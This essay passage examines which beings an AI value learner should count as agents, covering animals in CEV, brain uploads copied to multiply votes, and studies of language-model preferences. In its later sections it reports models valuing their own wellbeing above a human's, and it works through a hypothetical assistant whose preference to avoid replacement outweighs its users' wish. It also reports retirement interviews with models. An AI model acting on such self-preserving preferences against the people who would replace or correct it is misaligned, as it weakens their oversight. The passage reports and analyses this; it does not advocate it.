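One reply is that being human is what counts, regardless of what a particular human can do. The American philosopher Carl Cohen argued in the 1980s that rights belong to humans as a kind, so humans who lack the usual capacities still have them. An AI could apply this rule using a DNA test, without a theory of agency. Peter Singer and others object that favouring one's own species is like favouring one's own race or sex. The rule would also exclude a chimpanzee that had learned to talk and make plans for next year, because other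 chimpanzees can't.

Others appeal to potential, since a newborn, unlike a puppy, will probably grow into someone who plans and reasons. This test would include most babies, but not people whose disabilities permanently prevent them from planning and reasoning. It also leaves unclear whose wishes the AI should act on. If the AI should serve the adult the baby will become, its treatment of the child will help determine what that adult wants, so it could do well by raising someone who is easy to please.

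A third group of philosophers appeals to relationships. Eva Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, argues that what we owe people depends on their place in a family as well as their abilities. For value learning, this resembles the delegation reply, because the AI can learn from a mother what her daughter needs. If protection depends on actual affection, though, a much-loved dog gets more of it than a man whom nobody visits. Kittay avoids this result by stressing that everyone, including the lonely man, is some mother's child, but defenders of animals can object that piglets also have mothers.

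In a 2016 article, *What's Wrong with Speciesism?*, Shelly Kagan suggests that it matters not only whether a being is a person but also whether it could have been one, a view he calls "modal personism". A person, in this sense, is a rational being that is aware of itself and its future, so Superman is a person although he isn't human. A man who suffered brain damage at birth could have been a person if the delivery had gone better, while a mouse could not have been one.

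This would explain why an AI should pay special attention to nearly all humans, but it gives the AI little guidance on how to help them. The man who might have been a lawyer doesn't have a lawyer's ambitions. The AI has to find out what he actually likes, perhaps warm baths and a particular song, and it would do this in much the same way for a dog. Critics also ask why an unrealized possibility should matter. If a superintelligence could raise a dog's mind to a human level, Kagan would have to explain why that possibility is too remote to count.

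### Should mammals have a say in CEV?

Yudkowsky would base CEV on all existing humans, and his reasons for leaving out other mammals don't rely on any special human capacity. One reason is that including them could be a mistake, which the builders would then have fixed in place. If animals do deserve a say, humans who knew more and thought better would realise this and could give them one. Another reason is that animals' extrapolated wishes might be dreadful. Nobody knows what a squirrel would want if it could think far better than humans can, and animals might outvote humans in favour of a world in which they rule over other animals that suffer.

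Yudkowsky's main reason for leaving animals out of the extrapolation is political. CEV should be something that people can agree on without fighting over who controls the AI, and some people don't care about animals. Those who do care can use their own share of influence to protect them. The argument depends on this reason because the others would equally justify the builders in extrapolating only themselves. Including strangers might also be a mistake, and their wishes might also be dreadful. The political reason applies differently to strangers because, unlike animals, they can protest or withdraw their support.

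Small children can't do so either, nor can members of tribes that have never heard of AI, yet Yudkowsky would include them. His reasons are that ignoring powerless people seems unkind, that they will live in the future the AI shapes, that their relatives might take offence, and that "everyone alive" is a simple rule. But a young elephant will live in that future too, and many people feel that ignoring it is unkind. So only the relatives' possible offence and the simplicity of the rule remain as reasons to include these people but not the elephant.

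In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret proposes extrapolating the wishes of all sentient beings instead of only those of humans. Moret compares ordinary CEV to a version that extrapolates only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. Either version might turn out well, since a chief executive who thought for long enough might want everyone to flourish. But we would still reject both if we could have ordinary CEV, because everyone excluded would count only as far as those included cared about them. Moret thinks animals would be worse off under ordinary CEV than the excluded humans would be under these versions, since people tend to care less about beings unlike themselves and already cause farmed animals immense suffering for taste.

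Moret also replies to Yudkowsky that if animals might matter, the risk of harming them is a reason to include them, and that waiting to be sure isn't neutral. Moret argues that predators' wishes needn't cause much trouble, because their prey would be included too, and few wishes are stronger than the wish to escape intense suffering. *CEV: a utilitarian critique* agrees that whoever decides which beings to include puts their own values into the process, but takes this as a reason to doubt CEV altogether.

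Moret's sentience test may not make agency tests unnecessary, because an AI can extrapolate a being's wishes only if the being has some. Moret answers that every sentient being at least wants to feel good rather than bad. That is plausible for a chicken, which will walk away from something that hurts. But the AI would have to decide whether a worm that moves away feels anything, and researchers may disagree about this as much as they disagree about agency.

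When Moret posted the argument on LessWrong, a commenter asked about ants. The world has around 20 quadrillion of them, more than two million for every human. Moret replied that the AI should multiply the strength of a being's interests by the probability that it is sentient. Even with this discount, ants may still outweigh people because there are so many of them. If an ant has a 1% chance of being sentient, and its interests would be a thousandth as strong as a person's, it counts as 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 of a person. All ants together then count as 200 billion people, about 25 times the number alive.

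The commenter added that the land and food that support one person could support millions of ants, so the AI might have reason to shrink the human population. Moret thought this unlikely, because extrapolated ants might want something quite different and the AI would look for an outcome that suited as many beings as possible. But Moret didn't rule it out, and said the comments had made them less confident that anyone should implement the proposal.

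Another objection was that the argument is circular because it assumes that animal suffering matters. Moret accepted that it makes this assumption, which other philosophers have defended at length, and said the argument was aimed at people who share it but still want only humans in the base. In a further thought experiment, the members of a vast alien civilisation each slightly dislike our existence, and their combined dislike might outweigh our wish to live. Somebody pointed out that human-only CEV has a similar problem whenever a large majority mildly dislikes a minority.

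Moret identifies two risks in the proposal. An AI that cared about all sentient beings but weighed their suffering wrongly might do more harm than one that ignored them, and pushing for it could provoke a backlash that left animals worse off. So Moret concludes that there are very strong reasons to include all sentient beings, but that other reasons might outweigh them.

### Animals in current AI alignment

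More recent proposals are mostly less demanding. Tse, Moret and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment: The Case for Including Animals*, argue that we should prevent harm to animals when this requires little sacrifice. An AI could follow that principle without working out what a hen would want if she were wiser. *Positive Alignment* (2026) says developers should explicitly weigh human prosperity against the flourishing of animals, using structured assessments of their physical and mental welfare.

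Somebody still has to choose what the AI should aim at. *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* lists options ranging from general compassion to replacing all animal farming with meat grown from cells. One intermediate option assumes that capacity for wellbeing rises in line with neuron count, and that a minute of excruciating pain is as bad as 100 hours of annoying pain. Under the neuron assumption, the worm, with its 302 neurons, would have a tiny but nonzero weight.

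Language models may also attribute less mind to animals than people do. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), models with their safety training suppressed attributed more mind to chatbots and gadgets than people do, but still attributed less to animals. Steering the models towards claiming to be conscious raised their ratings of animals' minds only modestly above the human average. If models like these had to judge which animals have minds, they might carry out people's wishes for animals less fully than people intended.

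### Enough people who care enough

The delegation reply depends on humans still caring about animals after reflection. Michael Dickens was once fairly confident that extrapolated human values would include the welfare of all sentient beings. In *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings* (2026), he is less sure, partly because developers no longer seem to be aiming at anything like CEV. He still gives a 70% chance that an aligned superintelligence would be good for animals. Reflection could help a lot where people eat meat without thinking much about farms, but it will help less where people already know what happens on farms and don't mind.

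Yudkowsky expects a small group of these humans to be enough, because a bargain can take account of how strongly people want something. Imagine 100 people deciding about farming. Ninety-five would each give up 1 unit of influence to keep eating meat from animals, while 5 would each give up 30 to stop it. The 5 win by 150 units to 95. If a superintelligence can make meat that tastes the same without an animal, the other 95 have even less reason to resist.

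Wild animals are harder to protect in this way. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* raises the concern that people will create nature reserves throughout the universe, full of animals that suffer greatly, though its author would also like to see such reserves if people planned them carefully. *Animal welfare concerns are dominated by post-ASI futures* questions how anyone can be confident that no human would, on reflection, want to keep part of nature as it is. If 60 of the 100 people would each give up 3 units for this, they would outweigh the 5 by 180 units to 150. They may love animals, but they want a wood with foxes in it, and foxes kill rabbits.

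Caring strongly can even weaken someone's bargaining position, depending on what happens if the bargaining fails. In one version, a person picked at random decides everything if there is no agreement. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives enormous power to anyone who genuinely wants what the others dread, and Yudkowsky agreed in 2023. Suppose 1 person in 100 would create a future 100 times as bad for the others as their best future would be good. Even if the other 99 all wanted the same future, the random choice would be worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to each of them, so they would do better to accept a future worth nothing. Someone who cares intensely about wild animals could face the same problem with an ordinary nature lover, who wishes the animals no harm but would fill a thousand planets with them.

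## Uploads and copies

An upload is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain. Unlike a chicken, a good upload could argue, sign contracts and bargain over its own future. It would also be as easy to copy as any other file, so someone who disliked the result of a vote could add voters by copying uploads.

### How far brain emulation has come

Nobody has uploaded a person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains what it would take by distinguishing emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs. An emulation also reproduces the internal processes that cause those outputs, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on a woman's diary is a simulation. It may write just as she does, but if asked about a childhood holiday that the diary doesn't mention, it will probably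 invent one. An emulation of her would remember the holiday or find that it couldn't.

To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its wiring and recordings of how living neurons behave. They make the map by slicing and imaging a dead brain. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show individual connections is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and researchers have fully checked 104 of its neurons. Images of an entire human brain would fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives. Recording is further behind, since nobody has recorded 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in a nematode worm.

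The best-known attempt at uploading so far is a fruit fly model by the company Eon Systems. In March 2026, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) announced the upload and reported 91% "behavior accuracy". Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave the details. The brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons. A handful of them control the direction and speed of a virtual body, which had separately learned to walk by imitating real flies. The team chose by hand how strongly the brain's signals would steer the body. The model largely leaves out learning and internal states such as hunger, which changes how a real fly responds to sugar.

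The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, objected in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body that can already walk can make even random signals look like fly behaviour. Bing Wen Brunton's team soon demonstrated something close to this by connecting a model of a worm's neural wiring to a virtual fly's body and training the combination to walk, as The Transmitter reports in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Eon's head of engineering agreed that the company's fly was not a full copy.

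A newer map of a fly's nervous system covers over 166,000 neurons and includes the nerve cord that links the brain to the body, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Enthusiasts soon used it to make simulated flies that played video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that "we have not uploaded flies". The map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or delay, and one of the simulated flies had been trained on a single track and barely used its eyes.

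The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model on 14,000 hours of brain imaging from about 100 people. Such scans can't show single neurons, so even a very good model would be a simulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition.

### A faithful upload takes the tests

Suppose these problems have been solved, and a company makes a faithful upload of Helen, a healthy forty-year-old, and gives it a virtual body and flat. If someone tells Helen and her upload that the blue account no longer pays out, both will stop putting points into it, so both pass Kenton and colleagues' causal test. If they make the same purchases at the same prices, they get the same consistency score.

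Orseau and colleagues' agent-or-device test should also give the two the same verdict if the observer starts with the same assumptions about both. But the company may start with different assumptions, because it has the upload's file. Suppose that under the best agent explanation, each of the upload's last 100 choices has a probability of 0.9, so the whole sequence has a probability of 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. The company can predict every choice with certainty by running the file ahead of time. If the company treated the file as one possible "device" and gave it a starting weight of 1%, M_d is at least 0.01, and the odds favour a device by more than 300 to 1. A neighbour who chats with the upload but has never seen the file could reasonably call the upload an agent.

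A fourth kind of test is based on how a system maintains itself. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) require an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings through its own activity, to be the active source of what it does, and to act by its own norms, by which it can succeed or fail. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. A kitten being warmed by its mother isn't an agent in that exchange, because the mother does the warming. In the simplest cases, such as a bacterium that starves if it swims the wrong way, the norms come from the system's need to survive.

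Helen passes because she is alive. Her upload would fail a version of the test that required metabolism, because it doesn't eat, heal or build any part of itself. But Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency, not necessary, and they allow for self-sustaining networks made of brain activity or habits. So the upload might pass if it has a habit that sustains itself, such as playing the piano because it enjoys playing, and enjoying it because it plays. However, they also require that the agent's identity be at risk in some way, and an upload with hourly backups risks very little. An upload that worked to pay for its own electricity would probably come closer to passing than one whose family paid the bill.

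So the tests can disagree about a being that thinks and chooses exactly as a healthy adult does. A defender of the harmlessness claim has to decide whether the upload is a healthy adult human. If it is, the second premise is false, because the tests don't all agree about healthy adults. If it isn't, the third premise implies that the AI shouldn't learn from someone whose values may match Helen's exactly.

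The defender can answer that the AI loses nothing by ignoring the upload, since it can learn the same values from Helen. This is a good answer on the day of the scan, provided that Helen survives it, but after a year of different experiences their values may have drifted apart. Even on the first day, if Helen and the upload both say "I want to live with my husband", they are expressing different wishes, and he may not be able to satisfy both.

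### What an imperfect upload has to get right

The first uploads will presumably contain mistakes. An upload can get a great deal wrong about Helen and still count as an agent:

| Test | What the upload needs in order to pass | What it can get wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent or device | Behaviour that some goal predicts well | Which goal |
| Causal test | Changing what it does when its actions have new effects | What it is trying to get |
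| Consistency | Choices that don't contradict one another | Every one of Helen's tastes |
| Self-maintenance | Activity that helps to keep it going | Nearly everything about Helen |

An upload of Helen that preferred coffee, disliked swimming and had forgotten her husband could pass all four tests. Reaching a verdict on agency therefore requires a much less faithful copy than learning Helen's goals does. The Carboncopies Foundation says that a model without an individual's own memories is generic and not an upload, and proposes checking internal activity as well as behaviour. None of the agency tests compares the upload with the original in this way, so a value learner that treated the upload's wishes as Helen's because the upload had passed could be badly wrong about her.

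It also matters where the boundary of the upload is drawn. Much of the skill in Eon's fly was in the body's controllers, outside the brain model. A human upload would need software to turn brain activity into speech. If that software had learned to produce fluent sentences from a weak signal, it might supply a preference for tea that the brain model never had. A scan of the brain alone may also leave out part of the agent. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a fly nervous system in which many local circuits coordinate behaviour.

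Learning is the one feature that clearly affects a verdict. Imagine an upload whose connections never change, so that it can follow a conversation but remembers none of it the next day. In the causal test, it would resemble an AI policy whose training has ended, because it could never learn from repeated trials that the blue account had stopped paying. But if somebody told it, it would avoid the account until it forgot. So whether it passes depends on whether the experimenter tells it about the change or leaves it to find out by trial and error.

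### Thirty-three doublings

Suppose an AI gives every agent equal weight and counts Helen's upload as an agent. Copying the upload once gives her values another vote. After 33 doublings there are about 8.6 billion copies, more than the number of living humans. At one doubling a day, this would take about a month, if there were enough computers. Far fewer copies could swing a close decision. If a million people vote and one side is 60,000 votes behind, 16 doublings produce 65,536 copies, enough to put that side ahead.

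*The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* imagines 100 copies of a simulated world that never communicate but stay identical because they run the same program on the same inputs. It is hard to say whether each person in that world is one agent or a hundred. Even if a rule counted exact copies as one agent, an owner who wanted more votes could get round it by making a small change to each copy's surroundings, such as the colour of the kitchen, and waiting for their memories to diverge.

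Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that copying is only one way digital minds could come to have very large claims on the world. They could also cost less to keep than humans, think thousands of times faster, or have preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as that at least fourteen stars exist or that someone presses a particular red button once. An AI that tried to satisfy as many agents as possible on a fixed budget would do better to satisfy a million minds that want the button pressed than to house one family. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate one mind that outweighs a human with many minds that do so collectively. The difference matters here because limiting the number of minds would not stop a single mind from having an enormous claim.

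Giving every agent's preferences equal weight would prevent that, but Shulman and Bostrom note that a digital thermostat might then count as much as a person. Thermostats are borderline cases and take almost no computing power to simulate. Each needs to store little more than a temperature and a setting, perhaps two bytes, so 8.6 billion would fit in about 17 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has.

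### Ways to limit manufactured votes

Shulman and Bostrom suggest judging any restriction on digital minds by asking whether we would accept it for humans with the same abilities. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, most societies would probably limit births. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might require them to share one vote with their duplicates.

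That second rule amounts to weighting by lineage. Helen, her upload and all its copies would share one vote, so she would gain nothing by copying. But a copy that had spent thirty years in another city, with different friends and politics, would still have only a tiny fraction of a vote, although identical twins, who also began as one individual, get a vote each. Giving copies more weight as they diverged would be fairer, but then an owner could gain votes by raising them apart. A mind designed from scratch has no lineage, so it would have to share its maker's vote, and a company that made one might not have a vote.

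Caps would limit the number of minds directly, either through quotas or by requiring the maker of a new mind to post a bond that covers its needs. Bonds favour the rich, and quotas restrict a freedom that most humans now have. Either would also require inspectors to search private computers and decide which running programs are minds. Unless the inspectors' test matched the AI's, an owner could run many programs that the AI counted as minds but the inspectors did not.

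The AI could avoid continual inspection by counting only the agents that existed on a fixed census date, much as Kosoy's design considers only people who existed before the AI could change them. But announcing the date in advance would lead people to rush to make copies, and children born later would depend on the goodwill of those who had been counted. If Helen was counted and then died in the scan that produced her upload, the upload would either lose her place in the census or inherit it. If it inherited her place, every later copy could claim the same inheritance, and the AI would still need a lineage rule.

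Consent rules would forbid copying Helen without her agreement. They would protect her from a thief who stole her file. Her consent is also good evidence that a new copy would have agreed, since the copy starts with all her opinions. But the rules wouldn't stop Helen from copying herself to gain power, or stop an owner from editing one copy until it consented to everything.

Shulman and Bostrom consider a related problem with a bargain that they otherwise favour, in which digital minds get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. If digital minds made the economy a million times larger, the human share would still be 100 times everything we have today. To keep the bargain from collapsing once humans are outnumbered, they suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it. They acknowledge that designing someone to agree with you may be wrong, just as many people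 would think it wrong to edit a child's genes to make it respect its elders. They also point out that a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, and there may be no natural default. That seems a reasonable defence of giving minds good values, but the consent of minds designed to agree is weak evidence that the bargain is fair.

### Minds made to fit the test

The harmlessness claim depends on borderline cases being few compared with the adults on whom the tests agree. That is roughly true of infants and people with dementia, whose numbers don't depend on how an agency test classifies them. The share of uploads could depend heavily on how a test classifies them, because whoever controls the computers can choose how many to run and what kind. The fourth premise may still hold, since whether a test counts Helen's copies as agents needn't change what the AI learns about anyone else's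 values. But it can change how much those values count, and 8.6 billion extra votes would leave everyone else with less than half of the votes.

The defender's best response is to have the AI learn only from adults with living human bodies. Uploads and thermostats would then add nothing to the count, however many an owner made, and the disagreement between the tests would not affect it. This works, but it would take away Helen's say if she uploaded herself when her body failed.

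It also leaves the uploads dependent on the goodwill of the adults who are counted, some of whom would profit from the uploads' work. A strict agency test wouldn't protect them, since an owner can design minds to fail a test as well as to pass it. A company that wanted workers whose wishes didn't count could restore each copy of Helen from the same backup every morning, so that it lost whatever it had learned the day before.

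## AI systems

Companies run language models much as this employer runs Helen. A chatbot starts each new conversation from the same weights, the numbers its training produced, and keeps nothing from the last conversation unless it has a place to save notes. Unlike uploads, language models already exist, so researchers can run some of the agency tests on them.

### Dividing a hundred points

A language model did better than people on the economists' test. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, 25 budgets of 100 points to divide between two goods at varying prices. They did this for risky investments, money now or in a month, money shared with a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. They repeated each set a hundred times and gave the same kind of task to 347 Americans. The table gives average scores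 on Afriat's index, where 1 means no contradictions.

| Choices about | People | GPT | GPT, prices reworded | GPT, eleven options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The rewording only changed "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", which left every budget unchanged. In the last column, the model had to pick from a list of eleven divisions. People's scores also fell under these changes, but by less. Chen and colleagues suggest that when the wording is unfamiliar, the model uses phrases that are common in its training text, such as a 50-50 split. Their instructions also told the model that it was a human decision maker, so its choices may partly be predictions of what a person would do.

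### Choices about lives and parrots

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, moved from groceries to the state of the world. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer A or B, and the researchers put each pair in both orders. They then assumed that the utility of each event x varies around an average μ_x with variance σ_x², which gives

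P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If two events have the same average utility, the model picks each half the time. If their average utilities differ by the square root, it picks the one with the higher average 84% of the time.

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of events produced circular preferences. Fitted utilities predicted 92% of GPT-4o's choices, compared with about 50% for a program that answers at random. The researchers could also read much of the same ranking from the larger models' internal activity. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

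The results that alarmed people were the exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. To get such rates, they fitted the utility of saving N people from a country as a × ln N + b. If two countries have the same a, then N people from the first are worth one person from the second when

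ln N = (b₂ − b₁) / a

A rate of ten to one corresponds to a gap of 2.3 on the right-hand side. Halving that gap lowers the rate to about three to one but doesn't change which country ranks higher, so exchange rates can be sensitive to changes in the gap even when the ranking is robust.

### Good news or a decision?

A critic who reran part of the experiment suspected that the models were rating news rather than making decisions, because the prompt asked which of two "observations about the state of the world" the model would prefer. News that an American has been saved from malaria is partly bad, since it suggests that malaria is spreading in America. When the critic rewrote the options so that each one stated who would live and who would die, GPT-4o and a smaller version of it showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions.

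The paper's first author replied that the team had intended the models to compare states of the world in this way, and that the utilities had stayed stable under several other phrasings and through long programming sessions. But the author accepted that the models have no single utility function, and reported that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one to one.

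*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that the original paper's main findings do not replicate when a model may answer that it is indifferent. The original paper's first author defends forced choice by arguing that an indifferent model tends to pick whichever option comes first, so averaging over both orders correctly gives 50%. Khan and colleagues also gave five models an opinion survey and changed only the order or format of the possible answers. This often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries.

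*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) tested the effect of changing the task a model is doing when it chooses, a change that matters more in practice. Five models compared 50 outcomes, either when asked directly or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order held, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across settings was 2.47 times the smallest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death there when working on the school essay. It did so for two regions when working on the video script, and for none in the other three settings.

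In a companion experiment on one model's opinions of countries, changing the setting produced significant shifts in 37% of comparisons, compared with only 10% for paraphrasing the question. The utilities can therefore stay stable under most rewording, as the first author claims, and still not carry over to other situations, as the critics claim.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) describes a model's values as a distribution instead of a fixed point, though it finds a stable core in advanced models. This variation seems similar to the wavering preferences of Yu and colleagues' patients with frontal damage. But observing more choices would help less with a language model than with those patients, because the model's choices vary with the task, so their average depends on which tasks the observer sampled. Trhlik and colleagues also can't tell whether the preferences themselves change or only the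 model's prediction of what the user expects. For example, a model helping with a school essay may simply pick what is usually expected in a school essay.

### Choosing something and working for it

People usually expect someone who wants something, such as a cure, to choose it when asked and also to work harder when the work might pay for it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven language models do the same. They first fitted each model's ranking of outcomes, which predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures as competition entries. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low.

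AI judges that saw only the finished work preferred entries written for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since entries written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of the time. Entries written for harmful causes were worse, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with entries whose prompts named no sponsor.

The 14- and 19-month-olds in Kenward and colleagues' study also did not try harder for an object that had gained value. Both that result and the models' result have several possible explanations. The models, for example, may have treated the sponsor as part of a story. Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier work in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A value learner that gave a model whatever it ranks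 highest might therefore be satisfying preferences that have little effect on most of what the model does.

### Looking inside

All these experiments judge a model mainly by its outputs. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that behaviour can mislead in both directions. The best poker player at the table can lose to bad cards, and a mimic can act like an agent without working like one. They would look at how a system processes information, and they sort systems into three classes:

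1. A reactive system turns each input into an output and remembers nothing. A simple on/off thermostat is one.
2. A system with memory responds to past inputs as well as the present one, but by a rule that never changes.
3. An adaptive system changes its own rule as a result of what it has done.

They write the third class as

R_t = T_t[I_t] + noise, and T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)

where I is the input, R the output, T the rule that connects them, and G the way in which each output alters the rule. Only adaptive systems can be agents, on this view, but being adaptive isn't enough. One of the paper's own examples is an electrical component that adjusts its sensitivity to recent activity, and few people would ask what it wants.

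The paper doesn't classify chatbots. A chatbot with fixed weights looks like a system with memory, because the conversation so far affects its next word but the rule for choosing that word stays the same. But the paper counts recurrent neural networks as adaptive, and engineers usually fix their weights after training too. Kagan and colleagues reject Abel and colleagues' view that agency depends on a frame of reference, because agency would then not be an objective feature of a system. Still, someone has to decide whether a chatbot's saved notes, or the training that will produce its next version, are part of the system.

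Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* replaces a single verdict on whether a system is an agent with a profile on five dimensions: having goals, starting to act without a prompt (autonomy), affecting the world without help (efficacy), planning ahead, and acting for reasons. A plain language model has a goal only in the minimal sense that "predict the text accurately" is a useful description of it. It has no autonomy or efficacy because it waits for a prompt and produces only text. Connecting the same model to a browser and a bank card would raise its efficacy without changing its weights. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, also lacks efficacy but scores high on the other four dimensions.

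| Test | Chatbot with fixed weights | Personal agent that acts online and keeps learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent or device | Probably an agent, since "give a helpful answer" is far shorter than a list of its weights | Probably an agent |
| Causal test | Generally not, unless someone tells it that its actions have new effects | Probably an agent, if its learning counts as part of it |
| Consistency | High score in familiar wording, lower in other wording | Learning could change its tastes between choices |
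| Information processing | Unclear | Could be an agent |
| Dung's dimensions | Minimal goals, no autonomy or efficacy | Some of both |

The software industry's use of the word "agent" doesn't settle any of this. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of the field, finds no standard definition. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition emphasises that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. OpenAI's wording implies that the goal belongs to the user, so a value learner that came across such a system should try to find out what the user wants.

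### A learner that learns from itself

If the builders of a household robot tell it to learn values from any agent, instead of deciding whom to include, the result depends on the test of agency. Under a permissive test, the robot will learn from the parents, the children's AI tutor and perhaps itself, since a machine that works out goals and acts on them is a strong candidate for agency.

A robot that treats its own choices as evidence of what a family prefers could become very confident for no good reason. Suppose it is 60% sure that the family prefers the house at 18 degrees to 22, so it sets the heating to 18. It then observes that an agent has chosen 18. If it assumes that agents in this house pick what the family prefers four times out of five, the odds rise from 1.5:1 to 6:1, making it 86% sure. After one more evening it is 96% sure, though nobody in the family has touched the thermostat.

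The builders can fix this mistake by telling the robot to ignore its own actions. It is harder to exclude the tutor that copied the robot's settings, or a shopping agent that the robot instructed. Kosoy's design avoids part of this problem by never treating an agent as its user if that agent exists only because of the AI.

Other AIs also provide less evidence than the same number of independent sources would. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities, and they suspect this is because their training data overlaps. Ten AI systems that agree about what the family wants may share the same misconception. A robot that counted them as ten independent sources could overrule the two people it was supposed to be learning from.

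### Whose milk is it?

Many people now let AI agents shop and write messages for them, so the record of an adult's choices also contains a model's choices. Suppose a woman picks oat milk in 70% of the orders she places herself and cow's milk in the rest. Her shopping agent places 80 of every 100 orders and by default buys cow's milk in 90% of them. The record will then show 72 + 6 = 78 orders of cow's milk, and a learner that treats them all as hers will infer that she dislikes oat milk.

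Her consistency score won't reveal the problem. An agent that makes nearly all the purchases may well contradict itself less than she does, as GPT-3.5 did, so the record can look like better evidence about her when it is mostly evidence about the agent.

The harmlessness argument's fourth premise, that verdicts on other systems don't matter, can fail here. If the learner counts the shopping program as a separate agent, it will set aside the 80 orders and find her preference for oat milk in the other 20. If it counts the program as a tool, like Bohr's stick, it will treat all 100 orders as her own actions. The tests agree that she is an agent, but what the learner concludes about her tastes depends on how it classifies the program, which is a borderline case.

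A defender can answer that the learner only needs to know who placed each order, which the shop can record without a theory of agency. This works well for milk, but less well when the agent offers three options and she taps one, or when it drafts an email that she changes slightly and sends. Her silence is also hard to interpret, because she may not mind the cow's milk or may not have noticed it.

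Even direct instructions may not be a complete record of a user's wishes. Lassiter and Bent describe research in which users hesitated to give an agent instructions because they weren't sure how far it would go. If a user withholds a wish for this reason, it won't appear in any log.

### The same adults, a different aim

In the milk case, the learner is wrong about an adult. Two learners could also agree about every adult and still pursue different goals. Suppose a couple slightly prefer to replace their old AI assistant with a newer one, by 1 unit each on some common scale, and the old assistant's answers imply that it prefers to stay by 3 units. Both learners are right about the couple's preferences, but the one whose test of agency excludes AIs will recommend the replacement by 2 units to 0, while the one whose test includes them will recommend keeping the old assistant by 3 to 2.

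Much of this depends on how the 3 was obtained. The common scale is partly arbitrary even for comparing people, and Trhlik and colleagues' exchange rates suggest that the assistant's figure could easily be twice or half as large if somebody asked during a different task. If it were half as large, the couple would get their new assistant.

### What developers do about it

No major developer gives its models a vote of this kind, but some ask about their preferences. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences the model expressed about later models, though it did not promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more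 support for users who were attached to it. Anthropic then drew up a standard process and published some guidance for users. In early 2026, after Claude Opus 3 asked for a way to keep sharing its reflections, the company gave it a newsletter.

Anthropic has also let some models end conversations with persistently abusive users. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in 2025 that companies should instead avoid building AI that seems to be conscious.

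In an interview, too, a model may give answers that suit the setting. Trhlik and colleagues note that Anthropic itself reported in April 2026 that one model's choices shifted substantially depending on who asked and how. It would make sense to also ask a model about retirement during ordinary work and see whether the answers match.

### Should an AI's preferences count?

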